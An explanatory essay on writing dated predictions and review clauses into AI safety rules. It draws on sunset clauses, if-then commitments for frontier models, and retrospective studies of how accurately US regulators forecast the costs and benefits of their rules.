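# Should AI safety rules state their predicted outcomes and require a later review?

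## What would it mean to write predictions and a review into a safety rule?

Governments and companies write AI safety rules to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Many of these rules apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and deal largely with dangers that lie at least partly in the future. Whoever adopts such a rule is therefore predicting that a danger will arrive by roughly a certain time, that a safeguard will be ready for it, and that the rule's benefits will outweigh its drawbacks. If anyone records these predictions, it is usually in speeches and background documents. One proposal, which borrows from older practices in lawmaking and science, is to write them into the rule itself, with dates, and require someone to check them later.

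An invented rule shows the difference. As legislatures usually write such things, it might read:

> A developer of frontier AI must report any critical safety incident to the state emergency office within fifteen days of discovering it.

The duty is close to a real one in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers. They have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A second version of the invented rule keeps the sentence above and adds to it. All the figures are made up:

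> The legislature expects developers to report on time at least 80 percent of the critical safety incidents in 2028 that become known by any route. Without this rule, it would expect about 30 percent. By 1 July 2029, the state auditor must publish a comparison of the record with these figures. If the share is below 80 percent, the legislature must vote within six months on whether to keep, amend or repeal the reporting duty. If the auditor publishes nothing, the duty stays in force and the legislature must appoint an outside reviewer.

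The additions have four parts: a prediction, a date, a reviewer and a consequence. The reviewer here is the auditor, who does not run the reporting scheme. The consequence is whatever follows from the finding. It includes the last sentence of the clause, which sets what happens to the rule if the review is late, inconclusive or ignored. This default determines whether the rule's supporters or its opponents have to gather votes when nobody has acted.

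The prediction is the easiest part to fake, because a vague prediction can pass for a real one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls a set of AI policy milestones that Bommasani and colleagues had proposed "unworkably vague". One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks. A public database older than the proposal arguably met it already, in which case the milestone could not measure any progress made under the proposal.

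### Capability forecasts, delivery targets and effect predictions

A capability forecast is a dated prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. An example is "By the end of 2028 a publicly available model will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon." Laws can also contain undated predictions. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, a claim that no event could show to be mistaken.

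A delivery target states what a company or agency will have done by a given date. For example, when Google DeepMind introduced its safety framework in 2024, it aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

An effect prediction is a dated, measurable prediction of what a rule will change in the world, compared with having no rule. What would have happened without the rule is called the counterfactual (the 30 percent in the invented clause). Nobody can observe it, so someone has to estimate it. A year without a catastrophe proves little, so for catastrophes a drafter might instead make the prediction about a leading indicator, a frequent and measurable event that people take as a sign of a rarer and worse one. One candidate is break-ins to the computers that store AI models. Regulators have long distinguished between delivering something and having an effect. *Adoption of Recommendations*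 (2014), procedural advice to federal agencies from the Administrative Conference of the United States, recommends objectives that are "outcome-based rather than output-based" where feasible.

One kind of prediction in a rule can turn out to be accurate and another inaccurate. Suppose legislators expect that models able to help with biological weapons will appear in 2028, and they order a government laboratory to start testing models for this ability by that year.

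- The models appear on schedule while the laboratory is still hiring. The capability forecast was right, and the agency missed its delivery target.
- The laboratory opens on time and tests every model, but the developers would have run the same tests anyway. The agency hit its delivery target, and the rule changed nothing.
- The models do not appear until 2033, but the laboratory's early work exposes security holes, companies fix them, and break-ins fall by as much as the legislators predicted. The capability forecast was wrong and the effect prediction was right.

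A reviewer who reports only that the prediction came true has left out what people need to know to decide what to do with the rule.

### What older practices already supply

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but this difference matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort. In the mid-1770s, most colonial assemblies already kept a permanent committee to track which temporary laws were due for renewal. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended that limit by arguing that Congress would have to debate the army afresh every two years and vote in front of its constituents.

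A plain sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires. It doesn't require a prediction or any reviewer other than the legislature. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) distinguish this standard form from the conditional sunset, where expiry depends on an evaluation of the law. The conditional form adds a reviewer and some kind of test for the law to meet.

A review clause requires a rule to be reviewed by a set date or after a set event, while the rule stays in force. The UK Parliament's *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* made these clauses close to standard in British business regulations. A minister who makes such a regulation must either include a review clause or publish a statement that one is not appropriate. If the regulation has a review clause, the minister must publish a report within five years, and at least every five years after that,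 on what the regulation was meant to achieve, how far it has done so, and whether something less onerous would do.

That gives a date and a reviewer, though the reviewer is the minister responsible for the regulation. The Act does not require a figure to compare the results with, and a damning report has no automatic effect. If a minister ignores the duty to provide either a review or a statement, the regulation is still valid. Regulations that will expire within five years are exempt, so a sunset clause is in effect a substitute for a review.

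The European Union's main institutions promised less. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for an Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Regulation* (2015), they agree to "systematically consider" review clauses and to consider sunset clauses for certain laws. The text also allows for measurable indicators of a law's effects "where appropriate". The agreement became final in April 2016, as the European Parliament's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2016) records.

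Retrospective review means examining a rule after it has taken effect to see what it did and whether to keep or change it. A review clause can prompt this, but an agency can also do it on its own initiative or on a president's orders. US presidents since Jimmy Carter have periodically given such orders. Retrospective review alone doesn't ensure that anyone recorded predictions when the rule was made, so the reviewer may find no usable record of what the rule was supposed to do. Some predictions may be in the regulatory impact analysis, an agency's estimate of a rule's costs and benefits before issuing it.

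In 2014 the Administrative Conference of the United States tried to close this gap by urging agencies to plan the later review while drafting a new rule. It also urged them to consider publishing the rule's intended results with measurable outcomes, the method of evaluation, the key assumptions behind the impact analysis and a time frame for reassessment. With the agency as reviewer, the recommendation covers three of the four parts, but it attaches no consequence to a bad result and is not binding. A bill discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing in the following Congress would have required agencies to commit to a review plan and a time frame whenever they issued a major rule.

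In science, researchers preregister a study by publicly recording its hypotheses, measures and method before they know the results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* also requires them to report every analysis they planned. Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from presenting an explanation they found in the data as something they had predicted, a mistake that *The preregistration revolution* attributes to ordinary biases such as hindsight. A preregistration is worth more when it is more definite. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, predicting a range for the size of an effect makes a stronger test than a vaguer claim. Of the four parts, preregistration supplies the prediction, along with a method for checking it, but not the date, the outside reviewer or the consequence.

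### If-then commitments

Within AI safety, the closest existing idea to this proposal is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He calls the capability threshold that triggers the safeguards a "tripwire".

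The paper's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it for an attack, so a model that offered it to anyone could greatly increase the number of people able to carry one out. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines this person as college-educated but without deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months available.

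Once a model is past that point, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should not release or keep the model.

It is hard to test whether a model has reached the threshold. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky suggests substitutes, ranging from laboratory work on harmless stand-ins to simple questions about biology and chemistry. He would add a safety buffer, so that the developer acts when a model seems close to the threshold.

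All this is fairly precise about the model and the safeguards, but it contains no date. The closest it comes is a sketch of how a company might plan internally, "We expect AI models with the tripwire capabilities in N years", which leaves N blank. There is a good reason to omit the date, which is that people who think the capability is imminent and people who think it may never come can then sign the same commitment. The first group expects real safeguards soon, and the second expects little more than some testing. A companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), calls predicting which capabilities will arrive, and when, "a fraught exercise".

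The commitment also doesn't specify what Y should achieve in the world. It requires the safeguard to reliably stop a determined user, but a safeguard could do that while attackers moved to another company's model. The commitment has no figure for how far the risk of an attack should fall.

The reasoning behind it includes both missing predictions. One of Karnofsky's criteria for a good threshold is that the capability "might emerge relatively soon", which is a capability forecast without a date. Another is that the safeguards should, in principle, reduce expected damage by more than they cost, which is a prediction of their effect without a number.

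Of the four parts, then, an if-then commitment mainly supplies the consequence, which is triggered by an event rather than by a date, as it would be in a sunset clause. Karnofsky also allows for escape clauses that release a company from its promise if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. Developers do the checking at first, with outside auditors and regulation to follow if things go well.

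### The basic arguments

The first argument for the proposal is that people know little when they draft an AI rule. Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially suited to newly recognised risks, because they give legislators a fixed occasion to use what they have learned. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, writes that AI laws "become outdated almost immediately" and wants rules from people willing to be wrong and correct course. Frazier's example, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, is the rule that US truckers must put out warning triangles when they stop; applied to a driverless truck, it might mean paying someone to ride along and do it. With written predictions, a reviewer would know what to look for. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes comparing outcomes with predictions under explicit criteria for updating beliefs.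 *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which takes aviation certification as its model, would have each AI governance document state when its claims expire and who must revalidate them. Written predictions would also make officials and companies more accountable, because they would find it harder to redefine success afterwards. Finally, a built-in review may make agreement easier. Underhill and Ayres set out the reasoning for sunset clauses: opponents get a second chance to contest the law, and supporters expect a good trial period to win its renewal.

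The first objection to writing predictions into a rule is false precision. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that forecasts of the risks AI will add are always speculative to some degree, and a figure in a statute can look far more certain than the guess behind it. Reviews also take money and staff time. The Administrative Conference of the United States warned that they can draw resources from an agency's other work, and that without commitment from leadership they risk turning into "pro forma compliance". Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and Frazier, who favours them, concedes that a vague one leaves companies unsure whether the law will last. Opponents could also use a missed prediction against a rule that works. A rule that predicted 80 percent and reached 60 may have done a lot of good, but the official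 record would show that it fell short, and critics already complain that retrospective reviews lean towards weakening rules. Sunset clauses may not make agreement easier either. Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read a proposed law with no sunset clause, a standard one or a conditional one, and the clauses did not raise support overall. Liberals became more willing to back conservative laws that had one, but conservatives did not become more willing to back liberal laws that did.

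## How accurate are regulators' predictions when someone checks them?

Since the Reagan administration, US agencies have had to predict the effects of their most important rules in a regulatory impact analysis, but usually nobody has to check those predictions later. A few economists and government offices have checked some anyway, and their findings are the closest thing to a track record for numerical predictions in AI safety rules.

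### The third brake light

In 1983 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, ordered carmakers to add a third brake light, high on the centre of a car's rear. Randomised trials led the agency to expect that the light would cut injuries and damage from rear-end crashes by 33 percent.

Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, describes how NHTSA checked this figure in the 1990s. Its analysts used police crash reports to compare cars from model years 1986 to 1989, which all had the light, with cars from 1982 to 1985, which mostly did not. For each group they calculated the ratio of rear impacts to all other crashes, adjusted for the age of the cars. They used this ratio because bad weather and careless drivers cause both kinds of crash, but a brake light should prevent only rear impacts. The ratio was less than 5 percent lower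 for the newer cars. If the older cars had 30 rear impacts for every 100 other crashes (an invented figure), the newer cars would have had about 29, compared with about 20 if the prediction had been right.

The light also cost about twice as much as predicted, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005). With an eighth of the expected benefit at double the expected cost, each dollar bought about a sixteenth of what the agency had forecast. The same report notes that the light's cost-effectiveness fell over time and then seemed to stabilise. Drivers may have noticed the light while it was new and then got used to it, which might also explain why randomised trials overestimated its benefit by so much.

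Still, the rule's benefits far exceeded its costs, so a reviewer who used 33 percent as the pass mark would have failed a rule worth keeping.

### Benefits and costs across many rules

The brake light rule is one of 47 that the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews major federal rules for the White House, examined in 2005. The office included every rule it could find for which a federal agency had published estimates before issuing the rule, and an academic or a government agency had published estimates after the rule had been in force for at least several years. The rules dated from 1975 to 1996 and came from five agencies. The office counted a prediction as accurate if the later estimate was within 25 percent of it. Some rules had later estimates for only costs or only benefits.

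| Predictions compared | About right | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, 39 rules | 18 | 19 | 2 |
| Benefits without the pesticide rules, 26 rules | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| Costs, 40 rules | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Costs without the appliance standards, 34 rules | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The full count of benefits makes the agencies look more accurate than they were. Twelve of the 18 accurate predictions concerned pesticide bans, for which the "benefit" was that farmers stopped using the pesticide, and a ban that stays in force achieves this by definition. Excluding the pesticide rules, agencies overestimated benefits in 18 of 26 cases. A rule on formaldehyde in metal foundries had at most a tenth of the predicted benefit. A later study found no benefit from three workplace rules, on logging, scaffolding and electric power generation, though Lutter points out that it counted only deaths and not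 injuries.

Costs show no such pattern. Agencies overestimated costs slightly more often than they underestimated them, but the whole difference comes from six energy standards for appliances, because appliance prices fell faster than expected in four of them. Among the other rules, there were equal numbers of overestimates and underestimates.

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 environmental and workplace rules. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only three. This seems to count against the Office of Management and Budget's suggestion that agencies exaggerate benefits because organisations tend to produce information that favours their own plans. One would expect the same tendency to make agencies understate costs.

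The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, overestimated unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, about as often as they underestimated them. Many of their rules cost less in total than predicted because they achieved less than planned. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), a working-paper version of the study with 25 rules, found that agencies had overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure for nine rules and underestimated it for four.

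Researchers disagree about whether regulators tend to overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs. The Office of Management and Budget found that agencies had overestimated this ratio in 22 cases and underestimated it in 14. Winston Harrington reworked that list and extended it to 61 rules in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006). According to Lutter, Harrington found that both costs and benefits were lower than predicted, with no bias in the ratio between them. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018), Morgenstern made 34 comparisons across nine new case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

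*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) surveyed ten earlier reviews, some of them European, and in all ten, overestimates of cost outnumbered underestimates. Simpson, an economist at the EPA, doubted that such counts could show bias. If most rules turn out fairly cheap and a few turn out very expensive, an honest forecaster who predicts the average cost will be too high most of the time. Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost is misleading too. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the honest prediction is 100, which is either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it. The average of those ratios is 1.33, which looks like a 33 percent exaggeration.

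Simpson proposed a different test. If predictions are right on average, a line fitted through pairs of predicted and actual costs should start at zero and have a slope of one. For 18 rules from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, the slope was 0.95 and the starting point was close to zero, so the test found no bias. With so few rules, it could easily have missed a moderate bias, and Simpson warns in the abstract of the published article, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), against reading the result as strong evidence that the estimates are unbiased. Individual predictions varied widely, from about a fifth of the actual cost to eleven times as much.

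Simpson tested only costs. The argument about averages could also apply to benefits, but it probably can't explain the whole pattern there. In Simpson's worked examples, about 59 percent of outcomes fall below an honest prediction. In the 2005 exercise, 20 benefit predictions outside the pesticide rules missed by more than 25 percent, and 18 of those were too high. Chance and a lopsided distribution alone would be unlikely to produce such an uneven split.

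### Why the predictions miss

The sulphur dioxide limits that Congress set for power plants in 1990 are the standard example of a rule that cost less than people feared. Early estimates assumed that scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, would remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulphur dioxide and work about 85 percent of the time. Both figures turned out to be about 95 percent. Analysts also assumed that older boilers could burn a mixture with no more than 5 percent low-sulphur coal, but some plants managed 40 percent.

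Part of the saving came from changes unrelated to how firms complied with the law. Harrington and colleagues note that railway deregulation and other outside changes removed about two million tons of emissions that the forecasts had expected the law to deal with. The forecasters had misjudged the baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the law.

A useless rule can look successful if the regulator was wrong about what would happen without it. In November 2000 OSHA issued a rule to reduce musculoskeletal disorders, such as back and repetitive strain injuries, at work. It predicted that cases would fall from 647,344 to 517,344 after ten years of compliance. Congress and the president repealed the rule in March 2001, before it had taken effect, yet by 2003 cases had fallen to 435,180. Cases might have fallen further with the rule in force, so the decline doesn't show that the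 rule would have been counterproductive, although the Office of Management and Budget took it as a strong sign of that. It does show that OSHA badly misjudged what would happen without the rule. If the rule had survived and cases had fallen by the same amount, a reviewer who only compared the total with the prediction would have judged the rule a great success. In the invented example of an AI reporting rule, an error in the 30 percent expected without the rule could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

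Companies may also fail to comply. After OSHA ordered engineering controls on coke ovens in the 1970s, the industry spent far less than predicted, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues therefore count the agency's estimate of total cost as too high. The Office of Management and Budget counts it as too low, arguing that the controls proved infeasible and their true cost was higher than OSHA had thought. Both readings are reasonable. If a rule predicts a "cost" without defining it, the reviewer has to choose a definition while already knowing which answer each one gives.

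Companies often comply with rules in ways the regulator didn't predict. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) drew on 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. An earlier version, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), reports that for nearly 70 percent of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way from the one the agency had predicted. This is a reason to predict a rule's result but not how companies will achieve it, particularly in AI, where methods change quickly.

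### Which rules get checked

Researchers chose the rules in all these samples because they could find data on them, not at random. The Office of Management and Budget calls its 47 rules a "convenience sample". It had reviewed more than 1,100 major rules since 1980, about 400 of which imposed costs on businesses or on state and local governments. The samples also overlap. Fifteen of the 47 rules were among the 28 that Harrington and colleagues studied, and Harrington built the sample of 61 largely on the 47. The finding that benefits fall short in all three samples is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

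Harrington and colleagues looked for cases by searching the literature and talking to more than 50 experts. Several experts were sure that detailed evidence existed for a particular rule, but the researchers couldn't find it. Eight of the 25 rules in their working paper relied on economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation. Permits have a public market price, and economists are fond of them. Agencies had overestimated costs for seven of the eight, so a sample with fewer incentive schemes might have shown a weaker tendency to overestimate. Simpson later searched the 28 published cases for predicted and actual total costs and found only seven usable.

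Selection can also occur earlier, when an agency chooses which rules to issue. Suppose it has ten equally useful draft rules and an honest but imprecise estimate of each one's benefits. If it issues the three that look best, it will tend to pick those whose estimates were too high by luck. Harrington and colleagues describe a version of this effect, known as the winner's curse, in public works, where planners choose the components that look cheapest and the finished project goes over budget. They see no reason in principle why it should not affect estimates for regulation. It may explain some of the excess in predicted benefits. A legislature that picked the most promising of many AI bills would have the same problem, even if its forecasters were honest.

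### Two agencies with different data

Lutter searched the studies behind the 2005 and 2006 lists for rules with later estimates of both the cost and something close to a real benefit, such as injuries avoided. Lutter found five, all issued by NHTSA. For the other rules, the studies measured only costs, only benefits, or a stand-in such as acres no longer treated with a pesticide. Lutter concludes that most of the supposed benefit-cost ratios in this literature do not actually compare benefits with costs.

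The Office of Management and Budget gives figures for at least four of the five: the brake light, head restraints in light trucks, dual airbags and a change to the bumper standard. The regulator had overestimated the benefits of all four, by factors of about two to eight. It had overestimated the costs of two and underestimated those of the other two. Four rules is a very small sample, but they have the best measurements and show the same pattern as the larger, messier sample.

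NHTSA is good at evaluating its past rules mainly because older car models without a new safety feature stay on the road for years after the feature becomes compulsory, and the police record the crashes of both old and new models. The older cars serve as a control group, which shows roughly what would have happened without the rule. To measure costs, the agency's contractors take vehicles apart and price each component, so they don't have to rely on manufacturers, who might exaggerate. By Lutter's count, NHTSA had completed 92 evaluations since 1973.

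The EPA has nothing similar for air pollution. People breathe a mix of emissions from many sources under many rules, and analysts can rarely compare them with people in an otherwise identical city without the rule. To estimate a rule's effect on health, analysts usually have to put the change in emissions into an air quality model and then apply published relationships between pollution and disease, so much of the later estimate is itself a prediction.

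The agency's study of the Clean Air Act shows how much an estimate can depend on what is assumed would have happened without the rule. The study put the benefits of the Act's first 20 years at about $22 trillion and the costs at $523 billion. Its baseline was a United States without the Act, in which six metropolitan areas would have had dirtier air than Bombay. Lutter finds this baseline dubious, and notes that the study credited the Act with improvements that came from recession and the decline of manufacturing. The Act may still have been well worth its cost, since even a tenth of the estimated benefits would comfortably exceed the costs, but nobody can confirm the estimate by observation.

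The agencies differ in their legal constraints as well as their data. Some of the EPA's statutes forbid it to consider cost, so studying cost-effectiveness is less useful to it. But the EPA may weigh costs when it regulates pesticides, and it does not routinely check its predictions there either. Lutter thinks the lack of control groups is an important barrier to checking and, combined with the legal restrictions, the biggest one.

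Good records may improve the original forecast as well as the later check. Simpson describes a Dutch comparison of eight environmental policies in which the predicted total, slightly over €12 billion, was only 13 percent above the actual figure. The researchers who reported it credited the Netherlands' unusually good statistics.

Lutter considers creating control groups by randomly assigning some polluters to real pollution controls and others to a placebo. This would produce excellent data, but it would leave some people less protected than others, and companies would lobby for the placebo. Lutter recommends prizes for researchers who find acceptable ways around these problems. If a rule bound every frontier AI developer from the same day, its reviewer would lack a comparison group, much as the EPA's analysts did, unless the drafters had arranged some comparison beforehand.

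### What the written prediction contributed

US agencies have tended to overestimate the benefits of their rules, at least among the rules that someone checked. There is only weak evidence that they consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate costs. Errors in individual forecasts are so large that knowing the typical bias would do little to correct any one of them.

Reviewers could find these errors because the agencies had written down their predictions. If NHTSA had said only that a third brake light would improve safety, its analysts would have confirmed this without learning how unreliable the trials were. However, the researchers could include only rules with published estimates, so their samples can't show how often reviewers find errors when a rule has no estimate. Publishing an estimate also didn't ensure that anyone checked it later. In 2005 the Office of Management and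 Budget believed that most of the major rules it had reviewed since 1981 had never had a later analysis of their actual costs and benefits, and agencies had no general obligation to do one.

A rule can be worth keeping even if its predicted benefit was too high. NHTSA overestimated the lifesaving effect of airbags by a factor of three or more, but airbags were still a relatively good investment after researchers corrected the figure. To decide what to do about a rule after finding an error, a reviewer needs to know the smallest benefit that would justify the rule's cost, which a prediction alone doesn't provide.

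The reviewer also needs data, and someone has to start collecting it early. For the brake light, police were already recording it on their forms. Like the Administrative Conference, Fraas and colleagues want agencies to plan the later study when they adopt the rule, and they want the plan to cover the data the study will need. Lutter (2012), in *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy*, goes further and proposes that agencies design new rules so that their actual results can be measured.

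## Do agencies carry out the reviews they are told to?

Since 1980, the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required US agencies to review some of their rules. Section 610 covers rules with a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small organisations. Within ten years of issuing such a rule, the agency must decide whether to keep, amend or rescind it. It must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints people have made, how complex the rule is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how much technology and the economy have changed. The agency does not have to compare the rule's results with its original predictions.

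### Compulsory reviews that change little

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined nine agencies in *Reexamining Regulations* (2007). The agencies reported completing more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. Nobody knows the true total, because agencies often kept no record of reviews they did on their own initiative. A review of a single rule on rear-view mirrors also counts as one review, as does a review of 131 banking regulations.

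GAO distinguished mandatory reviews, which a statute or a White House directive required, from discretionary ones. The Department of Transportation adopted a ten-year plan to review all its rules, partly to satisfy section 610, and completed 406 reviews under it. GAO could find only 88 mandatory reviews at the other eight agencies.

Mandatory reviews most often ended with a decision to change nothing. Officials said their discretionary reviews led to changes more often, but GAO couldn't measure the difference because of the missing records. GAO could, however, check the changes to existing rules that agencies listed in December 2006. The EPA listed 64, of which 63 were discretionary.

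One explanation is that agencies had already fixed the problems. The Agricultural Marketing Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, completed 11 section 610 reviews and changed no rules as a result. For nine of them, it explained that it had modified the regulations "numerous times" before the ten-year review was due. It had made those changes because farmers and traders had complained or markets had changed.

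Another explanation is that some reviews were too superficial to find anything. One agency asked for public comments, received none, and concluded, without assessing the other factors in section 610, that its rule needed no changes. Officials at the Small Business Administration told GAO that they did no further analysis when nobody commented. A more careful review could find problems. OSHA, the workplace regulator, reviewed a 1988 standard for a safety system on factory presses and found that companies were not using the system. The standard required an OSHA-approved outside body to validate each installation, and no organisation had ever sought approval.

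The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, was an exception among the nine agencies. A 1996 law required it and other financial regulators to look for outdated or unduly burdensome requirements every ten years. The corporation made at least four rule changes as a result. The regulators also sent Congress more than 180 proposals for changing the law, and Congress passed an act based on them. The mandate applied to only one industry, and it covered statutes that the regulators could not change themselves.

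The agencies told GAO that one purpose of their reviews was to check the original estimates of costs and benefits, but GAO found only two reviews that focused on this. Most of the 1,300 reviews therefore provide little evidence of how well agencies predict the effects of their rules.

All nine agencies named lack of time and staff as the most critical barrier. Several officials said retrospective reviews were cut first when budgets fell short. The mine safety regulator did fewer reviews in 2006 because it was busy writing the new rules Congress had demanded after a series of mining accidents. Most agencies also lacked data from before their older rules took effect, so they couldn't measure what had changed. An agency that skimped on a review ran little risk of embarrassment, since section 610 requires it to announce the review but not publish the findings.

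### Does a 90 percent rate of change mean that most rules need reform?

In 2011 President Obama ordered executive agencies to plan reviews of their existing rules. GAO checked their progress in a second report, also called *Reexamining Regulations* (2014). Twenty-two agencies had planned 665 reviews. By the end of August 2013 they had completed 246 and taken final action on them. They amended regulations after 225 of these reviews, took another step such as revising guidance after 18, and decided to do nothing after three.

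Frazier applies this record to AI laws, arguing that if agencies find that rules need reform as much as 90 percent of the time, even after consulting experts and the public, legislators have probably made mistakes in statutes too.

The figure can't support that conclusion, because the agencies chose which rules to review. The Office of Management and Budget had told them to fill their plans with specific reforms that would significantly reduce burdens on the public. Suppose an agency has 1,000 rules and already knows that 30 of them need work. It puts those 30 in its plan and amends 27. Then 90 percent of its reviews have led to changes, even though it has found fault with only 3 percent of its rules.

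Many of the amendments also had little to do with bad rules. GAO counted 44 cases in which an agency was responding to a change in the law. Others were minor updates. One, for example, let customs officials announce seized property on a government website instead of in a local newspaper for three weeks running.

Some of the changes would probably have happened without the president's order. In *Learning from Experience*, Aldy (2014) looked at 37 rules, the first few that eight departments and agencies had listed for review. The agencies had finished 25 of them, and only 14 of those final rules mentioned retrospective review. Aldy suspects that some were already in progress when the agencies listed them. The order set short deadlines and soon required progress reports every six months, which gave agencies a reason to choose easy fixes and work they had already begun.

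A reform counted as "completed" can also amount to very little. In an earlier reform drive under President George W. Bush, the Office of Management and Budget counted 69 of 76 priority items as complete by January 2009. According to the Mercatus Center's *Perspectives on Retrospective Review and Analysis*, the completed items included an "internal issue paper" and at least two reports that recommended no change to existing rules.

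Frazier also contrasts the Bush years, when reviews supposedly changed little, with the Obama years, when agencies seemed to take them more seriously. Part of this contrast comes from what GAO counted. Under Bush, mandatory reviews changed little, but officials reported that discretionary ones often led to amendments. Most Obama-era reviews were closer to discretionary ones, since agencies had to have a plan but could largely decide what went into it.

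Neither set of figures shows how many rules need reform. The 90 percent is too high because agencies picked rules they wanted to change. The low rate for mandatory reviews may be too low, because agencies had fixed some rules beforehand and barely examined others. A thorough review of a random sample would give a better estimate. But Frazier's proposal for regular reviews of AI laws doesn't depend on the 90 percent figure, because laws on a fast-changing technology can be worth checking even if most turn out to be sound.

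The Obama-era reviews also produced new predictions that nobody had checked. Agencies quantified the savings from 38 of the 246 reviews. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services expected to save more than $5 billion over five years by relaxing requirements on hospitals and other health care providers. GAO did not assess whether agencies achieved the outcomes they reported, many of which had not happened yet.

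More recent US practice has leaned further towards repeal. In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 60 days to identify regulations to rescind or modify, including those that were unlawful, cost more than they were worth or unduly burdened small businesses. He did not ask agencies to compare each rule's results with its original forecasts, and they could hardly have done so for all their rules in 60 days.

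### New rules without a plan for their own review

In 2014, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advised agencies to plan a rule's review while drafting the rule. Aldy wrote the report behind that advice. For selected rules with large economic effects, typically $100 million a year or more, Aldy wanted the agency to publish a framework for reassessment in the preamble, the explanatory text that comes before the rule itself. The framework would describe how the agency planned to determine the rule's effects. Statisticians and evaluation experts from across the government would help design the study.

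A rule's design matters because it can create a comparison group. One of Aldy's examples is a 1996 change to US drinking water law, which required suppliers serving more than a certain number of people to send every customer a summary of water quality violations. Smaller suppliers only had to post the summary in a public place such as a town hall. Researchers could compare suppliers just above the threshold with those just below it, which were otherwise much alike. Violations fell among the suppliers that had to send out summaries. Some AI laws also apply only above a threshold, but with so few frontier AI developers, a similar comparison would be much less reliable.

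Aldy then checked whether agencies were already making such plans. The Office of Management and Budget's annual reports for 2013 and 2014 listed 134 major rules, including rules that mainly set government payments. None contained a plan for its own review, and only eight had resulted from a retrospective review. Independent regulators, such as those for financial markets, did not put a monetary value on any of the benefits of their 39 rules, so a later reviewer would have had no such estimate to check.

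*Learning from Experience* (Miller 2015), a George Washington University study with the same title as Aldy's, examined 22 rules that agencies proposed in 2014. Most were expected to have large economic effects, and the others were included for their importance or the public interest in them. Again, none had a plan for its own review. Miller's team also looked for five features that would make a later review easier.

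| What the team looked for | Share of the 22 rules |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the problem the rule should solve | 64% |
| A measurable sign of success | 36% |
| A way to tell whether the rule caused the result | 0% |
| A plan to collect data, or existing data to use | 23% |
| A date or period for checking the results | 0% |

Miller scored measurable signs of success leniently, giving a rule credit if it had a figure for any of its goals. A rule on electronic logs for truck drivers passed because the Department of Transportation projected that it would prevent 1,425 to 1,714 crashes and save 20 to 24 lives a year. This projection is close to an effect prediction, but it has no date for checking and no method for separating the effect of the logs from other influences on road safety.

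The EPA's proposal to limit carbon dioxide from new power plants was at the other extreme. The agency assumed that companies would build no new coal plants even without the rule, because natural gas was so cheap. On that assumption, the rule would have no costs or benefits, and a later reviewer would have no effect to look for. If emissions from new plants stayed low, that would be because of cheap gas, according to the agency's own forecast.

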